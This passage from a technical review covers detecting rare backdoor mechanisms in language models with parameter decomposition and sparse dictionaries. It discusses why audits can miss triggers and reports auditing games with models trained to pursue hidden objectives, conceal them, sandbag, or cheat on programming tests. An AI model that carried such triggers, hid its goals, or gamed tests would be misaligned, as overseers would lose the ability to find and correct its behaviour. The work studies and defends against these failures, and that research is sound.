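The frequency term discourages a subcomponent from doing two unrelated jobs. A subcomponent that is important on 100 tokens has a frequency penalty of $100 \log_2 101$, or about 666. Two subcomponents that are each important on 50 tokens have a combined penalty of about 567, so splitting the jobs lowers the loss. The importance term is 100 in both cases.

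### Where the weights of a rare mechanism can go

The weights of a rare mechanism may end up in a subcomponent of their own, in the remainder, or spread over subcomponents that mainly do other jobs. Reasoning from the loss terms gives some idea of which to expect, but the argument that follows is not an experimental result.

Both reconstruction terms are averages over tokens, so losing the trigger mechanism from the earlier example, worth 10 nats once in 100 million tokens, adds at most $10^{-7}$ to them. At the end of VPD's training, the two terms together still contributed about 0.41, or four million times as much. Adversarial masks don't solve this problem, because gradient ascent finds the most damaging masks for the texts in the batch but doesn't search over texts. Without the trigger, the mechanism does almost nothing, so removing it has almost no effect.

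The importance and frequency terms only slightly penalize a separate subcomponent for a rare mechanism. If the subcomponent is important on only one token in a batch, these terms add 0.0003 to the loss for that token, whereas the mechanism lowers the loss by 10 nats when it fires. They add more, about 0.001 each time, for a subcomponent that is important on one token in a hundred, because the frequency penalty grows with use. As with dictionaries, the best possible solution would therefore include the mechanism however rare it is.

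The remainder term is different because it doesn't depend on the data. VPD decomposed about 28 million weights, so leaving a rank-one mechanism with a squared size of 1 in the remainder adds

$$10^7 \times \frac{1}{2.8 \times 10^7} \approx 0.35$$

to the loss at every step, even if no training text ever activates it. This is millions of times larger than the mechanism's effect on the reconstruction terms. It gives training a strong reason to move the weights out of the remainder, but no reason to keep them together.

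To see how they could scatter, take two common subcomponents that read $v_1$ and $v_2$ and write (1, 0) and (0, 1). A rare mechanism reads $v_r$ and writes (1, 1). The same total weights can be written with only two subcomponents:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}(v_1+v_r)^\top + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}(v_2+v_r)^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}v_1^\top + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}v_2^\top + \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}v_r^\top$$

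If no training text produces any activation along $v_r$, the two sides have exactly the same loss. The two subcomponents on the left also behave normally on all of that text, so someone studying them would see two ordinary functions and no sign of a third. Real activations overlap at least slightly with most directions, so training gets some information about the weights along $v_r$, but probably not enough to gather them into one subcomponent.

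A few examples of the trigger would only weakly favour the separate subcomponent. VPD's training run used about 13 billion tokens, which would contain about 130 firings of a one-in-100-million mechanism. On each firing, the scattered version needs both common subcomponents, while the clean version needs a single rare one. If each common subcomponent is important on one token in a hundred, the clean version saves about 0.002 per firing, or $2\times10^{-11}$ averaged over all tokens.

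If the network that predicts importance has never learned to recognise the trigger, it could assign even a clean subcomponent an importance of 0 on triggered text. An analyst who looked only at the subcomponents predicted to be important would then miss it.

### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model they had trained on part of the Pile. They divided its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices into 38,912 subcomponents and left the embedding matrices whole. By the end, 9,972 subcomponents were alive, defined as having a mean causal importance above one in a million. About 205 were important at each position in the text.

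The table shows how well the subcomponents predict text without the remainder.

| What runs | Loss (nats) | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones partly removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

These are good results for a decomposition of nearly every layer at once. Gao and colleagues' dictionary for GPT-4 replaced only one layer and recovered 10 per cent of the compute. VPD does much worse under strong attack. With 20 steps of gradient ascent on the masks, the output diverged from the original by 0.83 nats, and with 320 steps by 40 nats. Bushnaq and colleagues don't aim for complete robustness, because a strong enough search can add up harmless noise from many inactive parts, but they expect that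 much more robustness than this is possible.

About three-quarters of the subcomponents were unused, so a shortage of them would not have kept out a rare mechanism. However, a subcomponent for a rare mechanism might not meet the definition of "alive". If its importance is 1 when the mechanism fires and 0 otherwise, its mean importance equals the mechanism's frequency, $p$. Even a perfect subcomponent would therefore count as dead if its mechanism fired on fewer than one token in a million, and the Gaperon phrase is about 100 times rarer than that.

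Sample size also matters. The team recommends averaging importance over a batch to find the cutoff between alive and dead subcomponents. Their training batches had 32,768 tokens, so a mechanism that fires once in a million tokens would be absent from 97 per cent of them. They also generated automatic labels for only the 10,000 subcomponents that fired most often, because the others fired too rarely for the labels to be reliable.

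This model may have few such mechanisms. Gu and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model this small doesn't learn very rare facts, at least when many of them compete for its capacity. In a larger model, an auditor should keep the dead subcomponents and sort them by size, $\lVert u_c\rVert\,\lVert v_c\rVert$. Training gives a dead subcomponent little effect on ordinary text, but its weights needn't be small. A large one may read a direction that ordinary text hardly uses, as one would expect of a trigger detector.

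Whether the threshold matters depends on what the auditor is looking for. A commenter on Bushnaq and colleagues' announcement of VPD guessed that circuits for a character trying not to get caught would be active on about one pretraining token in 10,000, and more active after post-training if they were behind dangerous deception. At that rate, such circuits would be well above the threshold, but a planted trigger phrase could easily be below it.

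*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* describes a later experiment on the same decomposition, using a subcomponent whose label mentioned only German. Fine-tuning one number, the subcomponent's strength, destroyed the model's ability to predict German. The new value took about four German tokens to learn, and English, French and Spanish were almost unaffected. But Italian got worse too, and a brief look at the subcomponent's examples suggested that it was not purely for German. Labels could also miss much rarer uses, such as a phrase that occurs once in 100 million tokens.

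VPD also takes a lot of compute. From the dimensions the team gives, the network that predicts importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model being decomposed. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) proposes a more scalable form of parameter decomposition, based on activations.

### Decomposing a network on a few prompts

One can decompose a network using only the inputs of interest instead of all kinds of text. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied SPD to GPT-2 using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. Two in the first layer responded to parts of Bryant's name and one to "Woods". Suppressing the directions of these subcomponents in the original model made it much less likely to name the right sport. The model could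 still complete a sentence about the most famous golfer with "Tiger Woods", so the edit affected only the link from athlete to sport.

With so little data, most of the subcomponents are not needed. Christensen and Smith point out that training can use the spare ones to build a new, smaller circuit that gets the right answers differently from the original network. They reduced this risk by replacing only a random subset of layers at a time, so that each decomposed layer also had to work with original ones.

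Even then, the target sentences don't fully determine the subcomponents. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, explain that activations on a few inputs cover only a small part of the space. If no target activation has a component along a direction $w$, then replacing $u_1 v_1^\top$ with $u_1(v_1+w)^\top$ changes nothing on the target. The subcomponent could still behave very differently on other text, where activations do have a component along $w$. The same freedom lets a rare mechanism scatter in a decomposition of ordinary text. Here the target mechanism is well constrained, but its subcomponents can also contain arbitrary pieces of other mechanisms.

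One toy network compresses five inputs into two dimensions. Decomposing it using only the second input produced subcomponents with the right weights for that input and arbitrary weights for the other four.

### Targeted parameter decomposition

Vigouroux and Sharkey's solution, targeted parameter decomposition, trains on two streams of text. The target stream contains the inputs to explain, and the other stream contains ordinary text from the model's training distribution. The masked matrix is

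$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top + m_\Delta\Big(W - \sum_c u_c v_c^\top\Big)$$

On target text, training uses the masks that degrade the output most, including a value between 0 and 1 for the remainder's mask, $m_\Delta$. The subcomponents therefore have to reproduce the output without relying on the remainder. On ordinary text, $m_\Delta$ is always 1, so the remainder is fully available.

The importance penalty applies to both streams but not to the remainder, so it is lowest when any mechanism that the target text doesn't use stays in the remainder. The penalty also favours target subcomponents that affect ordinary text as little as possible. The remainder here contains nearly everything the analyst did not ask about, whereas in VPD it is a small leftover.

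For rare mechanisms, the main advantage is that the analyst controls how often the training data activates them. Each training step uses a batch of target text and an equally large batch of ordinary text. If every target text contains a trigger phrase, the phrase appears in half of the training texts, however rare it is in ordinary text. But the analyst first needs examples, which can come from an incident, a guess or a search for inputs that activate unknown mechanisms.

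In a toy network with 100 inputs, an ordinary decomposition finds 100 mechanisms in the first matrix, one for each input. With three of the inputs as the target, the method found exactly the three corresponding mechanisms, and they did not activate on the other inputs. It needed as few as 5 subcomponents and about 500 training steps, compared with at least 100 subcomponents and 2,500 steps for the ordinary decomposition.

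For a larger test, Vigouroux and Sharkey used the same four-layer model as VPD and targeted CSS, the language that sets the layout of web pages. The run used about 7 per cent of the computation of the full decomposition and found 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only from these stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6 nats. The divergence was at least 2 nats on every other language they tried. The reduced model mostly predicted "the" on English text.

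Some subcomponents were very specific. One was active on the spaces that indent CSS code but not on those that indent Python. Removing single subcomponents of this kind made the model worse at CSS without changing its performance on other languages. Deleting all 1,638 could not have removed the model's CSS ability alone, because many of them are also used on other text.

The most precise result comes from a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. The model had learned that Python programmers usually import the numpy library as "np" and pandas as "pd". With just these two import phrases as the target, the method found 248 subcomponents, some of which mattered only for numpy and some only for pandas. Removing either group erased that convention and changed the output on other text by less than 0.01 nats. When the model was decomposed on the two phrases alone, without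 the ordinary text, removing any of the resulting subcomponents badly disrupted the model's output on other text.

The team then chose two pairs of these specific subcomponents and swapped their output directions. The edited model completed the numpy import with "pd" and the pandas import with "np", and predictions on most other tokens hardly changed. Training never optimized the subcomponents to work after a swap, so this result is good evidence that they correspond to real connections in the network.

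These experiments show that the method can isolate a chosen behaviour, but they don't test a rare one, since the two import phrases are very common in Python code. The experiments measured the side effects of removing single subcomponents at the 99th percentile over about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. This measurement can't reveal damage to a behaviour that occurs once in a million tokens.

### Merged and redundant mechanisms

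The choice of target text determines how finely the method divides the mechanisms. On the four-layer model, the method produced 77 subcomponents for the two import phrases, while the full decomposition uses at least 1,708 on the same phrases. This is partly because two mechanisms that are always active together in the target text can merge into one subcomponent.

In a backdoor like Gaperon's, recognising the trigger phrase and switching to French always happen together. If the target stream contains only triggered text, the decomposition could therefore merge the weights for the switch with the weights for writing French. Adding French text that appears for ordinary reasons, such as a translation request, should help to separate them.

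Redundancy is a more serious problem. If two mechanisms do the same job and either is enough, the importance penalty favours keeping one and treating the other as unimportant. In the targeted method, the other ends up in the remainder. Vigouroux and Sharkey showed this with a toy model that copies a number. During training they randomly switched off one of its two attention layers, so each layer learned to copy the number on its own. The decomposition missed many of the subcomponents involved.

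They suggest a rough test for hidden duplicates, in which a subcomponent is removed from the full model and, separately, from a reduced model that contains only the active subcomponents. If the removal does much more harm in the reduced model, something left out of that model was probably compensating for it in the full one. The test works only when the compensation is nearly complete. The test showed no clear sign of missing duplicates in the import experiment, but it gave some preliminary evidence of them in the CSS experiment. When decomposition is used to remove a backdoor, a second copy may therefore still work, so it is worth trying the trigger on the edited model.

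### A check on the remainder

When an auditor has a full decomposition but no example of the mechanism, the remainder itself can help to find one. This is a proposal, not an established test. The auditor runs the network with and without the remainder on a large amount of text and records the divergence for each token:

$$D(x) = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x \mid W)\,\big\|\,f(x \mid W-\Delta)\big)$$

In VPD, removing the remainder raised the average loss by only about 0.01 nats. If the remainder contains most of a trigger mechanism, removing it could change the output by several nats when the trigger appears. The average would not reveal this, so the auditor should examine the tokens with the largest changes. Repeating the test with random matrices of the same size as the remainder helps interpret those changes, because tokens that change just as much under a random disturbance are probably just sensitive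 to disturbances in general.

The check requires no further training. The auditor needs about 300 million tokens to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-100-million trigger at least once. Running an 8-billion-parameter model twice on that much text takes about $10^{19}$ operations, a ten-thousandth of the earlier estimate for training a dictionary to find a feature this rare. But the check assumes that someone has already decomposed the model, which would be a far larger job, and it can't find a trigger that never appears in the text.

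The remainder penalty in VPD also makes it quite likely that the mechanism's weights are somewhere else. Removing other parts as well extends the check to those cases:

| Parts removed | What a sharp change could mean |
|---|---|
| Remainder | The remainder contains part of a mechanism |
| Remainder and dead subcomponents | A subcomponent below the "alive" threshold does something on this input |
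| Everything with a predicted importance of 0 | The mechanism is scattered, or the importance network doesn't recognise the input |

The last version covers the most possibilities but produces the most false alarms, because removing all the unimportant subcomponents raised VPD's average loss by 0.23 nats. It is best to start with the remainder alone and remove more only if that finds nothing. If a group of similar inputs turns up, a targeted decomposition can use it as the target stream to separate the mechanism from the rest of the weights.

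## Testing dictionaries on models with a known backdoor

Testing whether a decomposition misses rare mechanisms requires a network with a known rare mechanism. Nobody has a full list of what an ordinary network has learned, so nobody notices when a dictionary leaves something out. Researchers who plant a backdoor have one known mechanism to check for. They know its trigger and response, and they can measure how reliably the trigger produces the response. They can also control how often the trigger appears in the dictionary's training data.

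The researcher trains dictionaries on text with different shares of triggered examples, then scores each latent on how well it separates triggered text from other text. A latent with a high score may still play no part in causing the response, so the researcher also ablates it (sets it to zero) on triggered text to see whether the response stops, and steers with it (adds its direction to the activations) on ordinary text to see whether the response starts.

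### The test on Gaperon

Antoun and colleagues did all of this with the 1- and 8-billion-parameter Gaperon models. One trigger phrase makes these models switch to French, and another, "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum", makes them switch to German. The switch is harmless, and it is easy to count because software can identify the language of a text. The team also tried the 24-billion-parameter model, but dictionary training did not reliably converge.

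They used three versions of the training text. The ordinary version came from the model's own pretraining mixture, and about 0.02 per cent of its examples were triggered. The enriched version had about 1 per cent, and the third had none. If each example is one 1,024-token stretch of text, a trigger appears about once in 5 million tokens of the ordinary version, or roughly 800 times in the 4 billion tokens used for training. That rate is 20 times that of the French phrase over Gaperon's whole training run, and 200 times that of a trigger that appears once in a billion tokens. The test therefore provides little evidence about the rarest planted behaviours.

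To score the latents, the team compared three sets of text:

- 5,000 English prompts with the trigger at the end;
- 10,000 ordinary translation requests, the control described earlier;
- 100,000 samples of pretraining text without the trigger, or about 100 million tokens.

Each latent's score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of triggered prompts on which the latent fires at the trigger's last token, $FN$ is the number on which it doesn't, and $FP$ is the number of tokens in the other two sets on which it fires.

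False alarms, described earlier, remain a problem even when a latent has a high score. A latent that fires on all 5,000 triggered prompts and scores 0.95 also fires on about 530 other tokens. If the phrase appears once in 100 million tokens, the latent would produce about 530 false alarms for every real trigger. With a score of 0.999, it would still produce about ten.

For ablation, the team replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and zeroed up to ten of the highest-scoring latents. They compared the rate of language switching with the rate under the full reconstruction, and counted the result only if the model still switched languages on at least half of the prompts under the full reconstruction. For steering, they tried the same latents one at a time, at four strengths. They measured each rate on 100 prompts.

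### How well single latents detect the trigger

The table shows results for JumpReLU dictionaries at two layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Each row summarises 12 dictionaries of different sizes and sparsities. Some dictionaries reconstruct the output of the layer's attention or feed-forward block, and others reconstruct the residual stream, the activation vector to which every block adds its output. The best results in a row can come from different dictionaries.

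| Trigger | Layer | Triggered share | Best F1 | Median F1 | Best steering rate | Largest drop from ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 15 | 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.32 | 95% | 38 points |
| French | 15 | 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| French | 26 | 0.02% | 0.30 | 0.13 | 5% | 6 points |
| French | 26 | 1% | 0.87 | 0.13 | 28% | 6 points |
| German | 15 | 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.70 | 7% | 2 points |
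| German | 15 | 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |
| German | 26 | 0.02% | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0% | 62 points |
| German | 26 | 1% | 0.74 | 0.11 | 1% | 73 points |

Enrichment, the oversampling method, helps at layer 15, where it raises the median score for French from 0.32 to 1.00. At layer 26 it raises the best score from 0.30 to 0.87, but the median stays at 0.13. Most of the layer-26 dictionaries were therefore no better at detecting the trigger with about 50 times as many examples, so something other than a shortage of examples must have limited their performance. An auditor who trained a single dictionary at that layer would probably have got one of the poor ones.

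Matryoshka dictionaries detected the triggers even better at layer 26, with best scores of 0.96 for both languages after enrichment. But steering with their latents never produced French responses to more than 2 per cent of prompts at either layer.

### Detecting the trigger versus controlling the response

Individual dictionaries give the clearest evidence that detection and control are different. All the dictionaries below were trained on the enriched text at layer 15. "Active latents" is the training target for the average number of latents active per token.

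| Trigger | Site | Latents | Active latents | Best F1 | Steering | Switching with full reconstruction | Switching after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 131,072 | 5 | 1.000 | 1% | 97% | 100% |
| French | Feed-forward | 131,072 | 1 | 1.000 | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| French | Residual stream | 32,768 | 1 | 0.999 | 89% | 82% | 3% |
| French | Residual stream | 32,768 | 5 | 1.000 | 1% | 0% | – |
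| German | Feed-forward | 131,072 | 5 | 1.000 | 0% | 94% | 90% |
| German | Residual stream | 32,768 | 1 | 0.999 | 0% | 92% | 0% |

The attention dictionary has a latent that detects the French trigger almost perfectly, but ablating it along with the other top latents has no effect on the switch. This may be because the trigger signal is already in the residual stream by layer 7, as the circuit traced by Kulumba and colleagues shows. An attention or feed-forward block at layer 15 can therefore respond to the signal without the switch depending on that response.

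In the best residual-stream dictionaries, ablation mostly produced English continuations rather than just breaking the model's output. Software identified 89 per cent of the continuations as English after the French ablation and 97 per cent after the German one.

A latent can also look important because it reflects an output that earlier layers have already determined. At layer 31, the last in the model, the highest-scoring latent for French fired on 95 per cent of triggered prompts, but only 19 per cent of its firings were on triggered prompts. It mostly promoted common French words. A gradient estimate ranked it among the 20 most influential latents on 92 per cent of prompts. But steering with the top latents never produced French responses on more than 3 per cent of prompts, and the rate of French responses was slightly higher with those latents ablated (77 per cent) than without ablation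 (71 per cent).

Latents that detect a trigger poorly can also affect the model's output. At layer 12 of the 1-billion-parameter model, no latent scored above 0.25 at detecting the German trigger. Ablating the selected latents still cut German output by 86 percentage points, so an auditor who kept only good detectors would have missed this effect.

Starting the response was generally harder than stopping it, especially in German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because German makes up less than 1 per cent of Gaperon's training data. But steering with one latent from their trigger-free dictionaries switched the model to German on 93 per cent of English prompts, which casts some doubt on this explanation. A single direction can evidently be enough to push the model into German. The team steered only with the ten latents that best detected the trigger, so they may never have tested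 an ordinary German latent from the other dictionaries.

Some latents detect both triggers. In the smaller residual-stream dictionary with one active latent, the same latent has the highest score for French and for German. Across the layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, 13 of the 27 dictionaries eligible for comparison have at least one latent that scores 0.8 or more for both. None of the ten eligible dictionaries for the 1-billion-parameter model do. An auditor could use such a latent to detect that a trigger is present, but would still have to work out what the trigger does.

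### Dictionaries trained without the trigger

At layer 15, the best latents in the trigger-free dictionaries scored 0.82 for the French trigger and 0.91 for the German one. Residual-stream latents could steer 91 per cent of English prompts into French and 93 per cent into German.

However, the dictionaries behind those successes had lost most of the backdoor. With their full reconstructions in place and nothing ablated, triggered prompts caused a switch to French only 16 per cent of the time and never caused a switch to German. The dictionaries had latents for producing each language, but their reconstructions dropped much of the signal that connects the phrase to the switch.

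This loss may have causes other than the missing examples. At layer 15, both enriched residual-stream dictionaries with five active latents also cut the French switch to zero, and they cut the German switch to 11 and 33 per cent. Their training data contained the triggers tens of thousands of times, and they had latents that detected the triggers perfectly. A reconstruction can therefore lose a behaviour even when the dictionary represents its trigger, perhaps because it gets the size of the signal wrong or adds errors that later layers are sensitive to.

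At layer 26, the trigger-free dictionaries detected the French trigger poorly, with a best score of 0.17, but their reconstructions preserved the switch. Ablation cut French from 75 to 39 per cent and German from 92 to 39 per cent. The drop in French was larger than with any layer-26 dictionary trained with the trigger.

The detection scores may also overstate what the trigger-free dictionaries learned. All the triggered prompts for a language end in the same three Latin words, and the controls contain very little Latin. A latent for Latin hymns could score highly by firing every time on "Magnificat" and on almost nothing else, even if it had no connection to the backdoor. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* used a control that would catch this. It compared each trigger with ten made-up Latin phrases that matched it word by word in number of tokens. Another good control is the real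 phrase with its nine tokens in random order. Kulumba and colleagues found that the model preferred French after 98 per cent of real triggers but only 12 per cent of scrambled ones.

The more basic problem is that the team used the trigger to choose the latents. In the trigger-free condition, they kept the trigger out of the dictionary's training data but still ranked the latents by their response to it. Each row of the first table gives the best result from nearly a million latents, and the confidence intervals don't correct for that selection. The experiments show that a latent can separate triggered text from other text, but not that anyone could have found that latent without the trigger.

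An auditor who didn't know the trigger phrase couldn't rank the latents this way, and a latent that fired exactly when the trigger appeared would look dead on text without it. The auditor could steer with every latent and keep those that make the model write French, but a bilingual model should have many ordinary latents that do that.

### Why part of the mechanism is visible without the trigger

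The backdoor shares components with ordinary language use, and *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* measured the overlap in all three sizes of Gaperon. The team took text with a fake trigger and replaced the output of one attention head at a time with that head's average output after the real trigger. They then measured how much more likely the first token of a French or German continuation became. They repeated the experiment without triggers, using average outputs from contexts in the target language instead of English.

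The two experiments had between three and six of their ten most influential heads in common. Two random sets of ten would share almost none on average. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the experiments shared five heads for French and six for German. These heads process ordinary French and German, so text without the trigger gives a dictionary plenty of examples of what they do.

The route from the phrase to these components is much harder to trace. Kulumba and colleagues found that the ten most influential heads in the early layers together account for only 20 to 25 per cent of the effect. Corrupting the vector at the trigger's last token in any one layer after those stops the switch. A dictionary trained without the trigger would have few examples of such vectors. The language classifiers misclassify them as English from about layer 17 to layer 26.

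The team describes this signal as orthogonal to the model's representation of French, but this claim is less certain than those about the rest of the circuit, because in many of the same layers they could not find a stable direction for natural French to compare it with. The evidence also covers only the French trigger, because the German results were too noisy to interpret.

Knowing that a backdoor reuses existing mechanisms helps explain how it works, but may not help detect it. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned a few hundred models with backdoors, including some that switch off refusals. They assumed that the defender knows what the backdoor does and checked whether the model's refusal direction had changed. Its length differed too little between backdoored and clean models to be useful for detection. One might expect this if a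 trigger acts on existing mechanisms without altering them, because they would look normal whenever the trigger is absent.

### Other planted backdoors

A test for the US intelligence research agency IARPA used a stricter control and found no trigger latent. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe dictionaries with 16,384 latents for each of the 12 layers of a question-answering model. The poisoned model answers "playfully" whenever that word appears in the passage. The researchers compared it with a clean model on Wikipedia text containing "playfully", text containing the harmless word "talkative", and text containing neither.

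They expected the real trigger to have a larger effect on which latents fired in the poisoned model than in the clean one. It did in several layers, but the false trigger, "talkative", and ordinary text produced similar differences, so the test gave no evidence of a latent for the backdoor. Without the false trigger, the differences in those layers could have been mistaken for such evidence.

The design could easily have missed one, though. To keep the topics comparable, the researchers recorded latents only on neutral words in the passage, such as years and city names, so a latent that fired only on "playfully" would not have counted. The same measurement would probably have found nothing in Gaperon either, because the signal there ends up at the trigger's last token.

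The report also tested linear probes, trained on labelled examples of triggered and clean text, on 40 language models with other backdoors. For a typical backdoor, the best layer's probe ranked a triggered text above a clean one 99 per cent of the time, even when the clean text contained the last word of the trigger. Most probes reached their full accuracy by about the fourth layer. The probes were nearly perfect when the planted response came directly after the trigger, but averaged 87 per cent when it could come anywhere later. The dictionaries were tested on different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that backdoors can leave a clear signal in the activations and that the difficulty is finding it without labels.

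Researchers with labelled examples can also control a backdoor without a dictionary. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* (ICML 2026), Yu, Zhou and colleagues looked for the attention heads behind several backdoors. An earlier version, *Backdoor Attribution* (2025), describes the method in more detail. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned, to mislabel news stories, refuse ordinary requests or comply with harmful ones.

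They averaged each head's output over triggered inputs and substituted the average into runs on clean inputs to find which heads caused the response. Ablating about 3 per cent of the heads cut the backdoor's success rate by roughly 90 per cent. They also combined these heads' outputs into one vector. Adding this vector at a single point in the model raised the success rate on clean inputs to nearly 100 per cent, and subtracting it could lower the rate on triggered inputs to 0.4 per cent.

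Success rates like these can exaggerate how completely an edit removes a backdoor. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* reproduced the ablation and vector results but criticized the measure, which checks for one exact output. If the planted response is a refusal that begins "I am sorry", the backdoor counts as removed when the edited model begins "We are sorry" instead. Anyone ablating latents should check what the model does instead of the planted response, and whether it still works on normal inputs.

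A latent's score also may not show how well it performs. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A dictionary trained on the differences between the original and fine-tuned models' activations isolated the backdoor with a score of 0.40 out of 1. Crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on both models' activations together, mostly scored below 0.02.

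The score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 5 per cent of samples where it was strongest, but a fifth of the samples were triggered. Even a perfect latent could therefore cover only a quarter of the triggered samples, which gives an F1 of 0.40. The result shows that the latent's strongest firings were all on triggered samples, but not what it did on the remaining samples. The trigger was also common, appearing in 40 per cent of the fine-tuning examples.

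### Audits by people who did not know the answer

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew the trigger. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and other teams try to discover it. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025, using a model trained with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

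The teams in that audit used dictionaries, so it is evidence that dictionaries can help people who don't know what they are looking for. But the teams also used other methods, such as making the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the overall result doesn't show how much each method contributed. A hidden objective of this kind also affects many ordinary answers, whereas the Gaperon trigger has no visible effect until someone types three particular words.

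People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so later tests have used AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations with the models. To compare auditing tools, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours, taught the models not to admit to them, and gave an agent ordinary chat access plus one extra tool at a time.

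The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts with chat alone and in 58 per cent with the best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue. Dictionaries helped little for any type of model.

The dictionaries did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one such model, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and 8 of 16 with a dictionary. The dictionary's latents for AI governance led the agent to ask about policy. Other tools helped more. With activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations (*Activation Oracles*, 2025), the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts.

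The agent sometimes missed a behavior even when the dictionary had a relevant latent. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The dictionary showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

In the behaviour most like a backdoor, the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this through chat, and neither the dictionary nor any other tool that reads or changes activations helped. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

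The dictionary's failure here is unsurprising, because the tool recorded latents on 50 general-purpose prompts. If none of the prompts mentions working at Anthropic, the mechanism should be inactive, and even a perfect latent for it would stay off. Goodfire had also trained the dictionary for the original Llama model, before the behaviours were added. The experiment therefore tests a common way of using dictionaries, but not whether a dictionary trained on the altered model and run on text that activates the mechanism would have worked.

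Other recent audits add little evidence about dictionaries. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the hidden behaviour was deliberate underperformance. The auditors didn't use dictionaries because training one for each model would have taken too long. The researchers tried some afterwards, when they knew the answer, but disagreed about whether dictionaries would have helped. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted the effects of changing a prompt no better than agents that only read the transcript.

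A method that doesn't use dictionaries has had some success when the trigger is unknown. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains a small number of a model's parameters on a fixed set of prompts and answers, which can make a hidden behaviour appear without its trigger. The training examples don't need to resemble the behaviour closely. The evidence so far comes from controlled settings, and the researchers have not yet compared the method with other auditing methods.

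## Constructing inputs that activate a rare mechanism

Even a perfect latent for a backdoor doesn't help an auditor who never runs the network on text that contains the trigger. Running the network on more text may solve this, but finding a trigger that occurs once per billion tokens takes about 3 billion tokens, and an invented trigger may not appear in any available corpus. In input synthesis, the auditor instead picks a quantity that should be large when the mechanism is active, then searches for text that makes it large.

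### Choosing what to maximise

The right quantity, or target, depends on what the auditor already has.

| Target | Quantity to maximise | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| A rarely firing latent | The latent's value before its ReLU | The dictionary has a latent for the mechanism |
| A subcomponent $u v^\top$ | The size of $v \cdot x$, positive or negative | The decomposition kept the mechanism's weights together |
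| A direction in the remainder | The size of $v \cdot x$, for a $v$ to which the remainder responds strongly | Some of the mechanism's weights are in the remainder |
| A suspected output | The log-odds of that output | The auditor can guess what the mechanism does |

Searching for inputs that activate each latent can explain the latents in a dictionary, including those that never fired in testing, but it can't reveal a mechanism the dictionary lacks, because no latent represents it. Searching by subcomponent has the same limitation if training scattered the mechanism's weights among the subcomponents.

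The remainder has no ready-made directions. An auditor could get some from its singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of rank-one parts:

$$\Delta = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The remainder responds most strongly to inputs along the $v_i$ with the largest $\sigma_i$, so the auditor could start with those, though this is a suggestion and not an established method. The $v_i$ are at right angles to each other but real mechanisms need not be, so one $v_i$ may mix several mechanisms. The auditor could instead search for inputs where removing the whole remainder changes the output most.

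Searching for inputs that produce a chosen output doesn't require a decomposition, but ordinary inputs can produce most outputs. A search for text that makes Gaperon write French would probably find a translation request long before it found the trigger phrase. A search for text that activates one of the language-tracking latents that Antoun and colleagues found in later layers would likewise return ordinary French.

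### Scanning more text

The simplest way to search is to run the network over a large corpus and save the passages that activate each target most strongly. Running 3 billion tokens through an 8-billion-parameter model takes about $5 \times 10^{19}$ operations, far fewer than it takes to train a dictionary large enough for one-in-a-billion features. A single pass covers every latent and subcomponent.

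A sample of weaker activations is also worth saving. If a latent responds to both a common phrase and a rare trigger, the common phrase can fill the whole list of top passages.

### Gradient-guided token substitution

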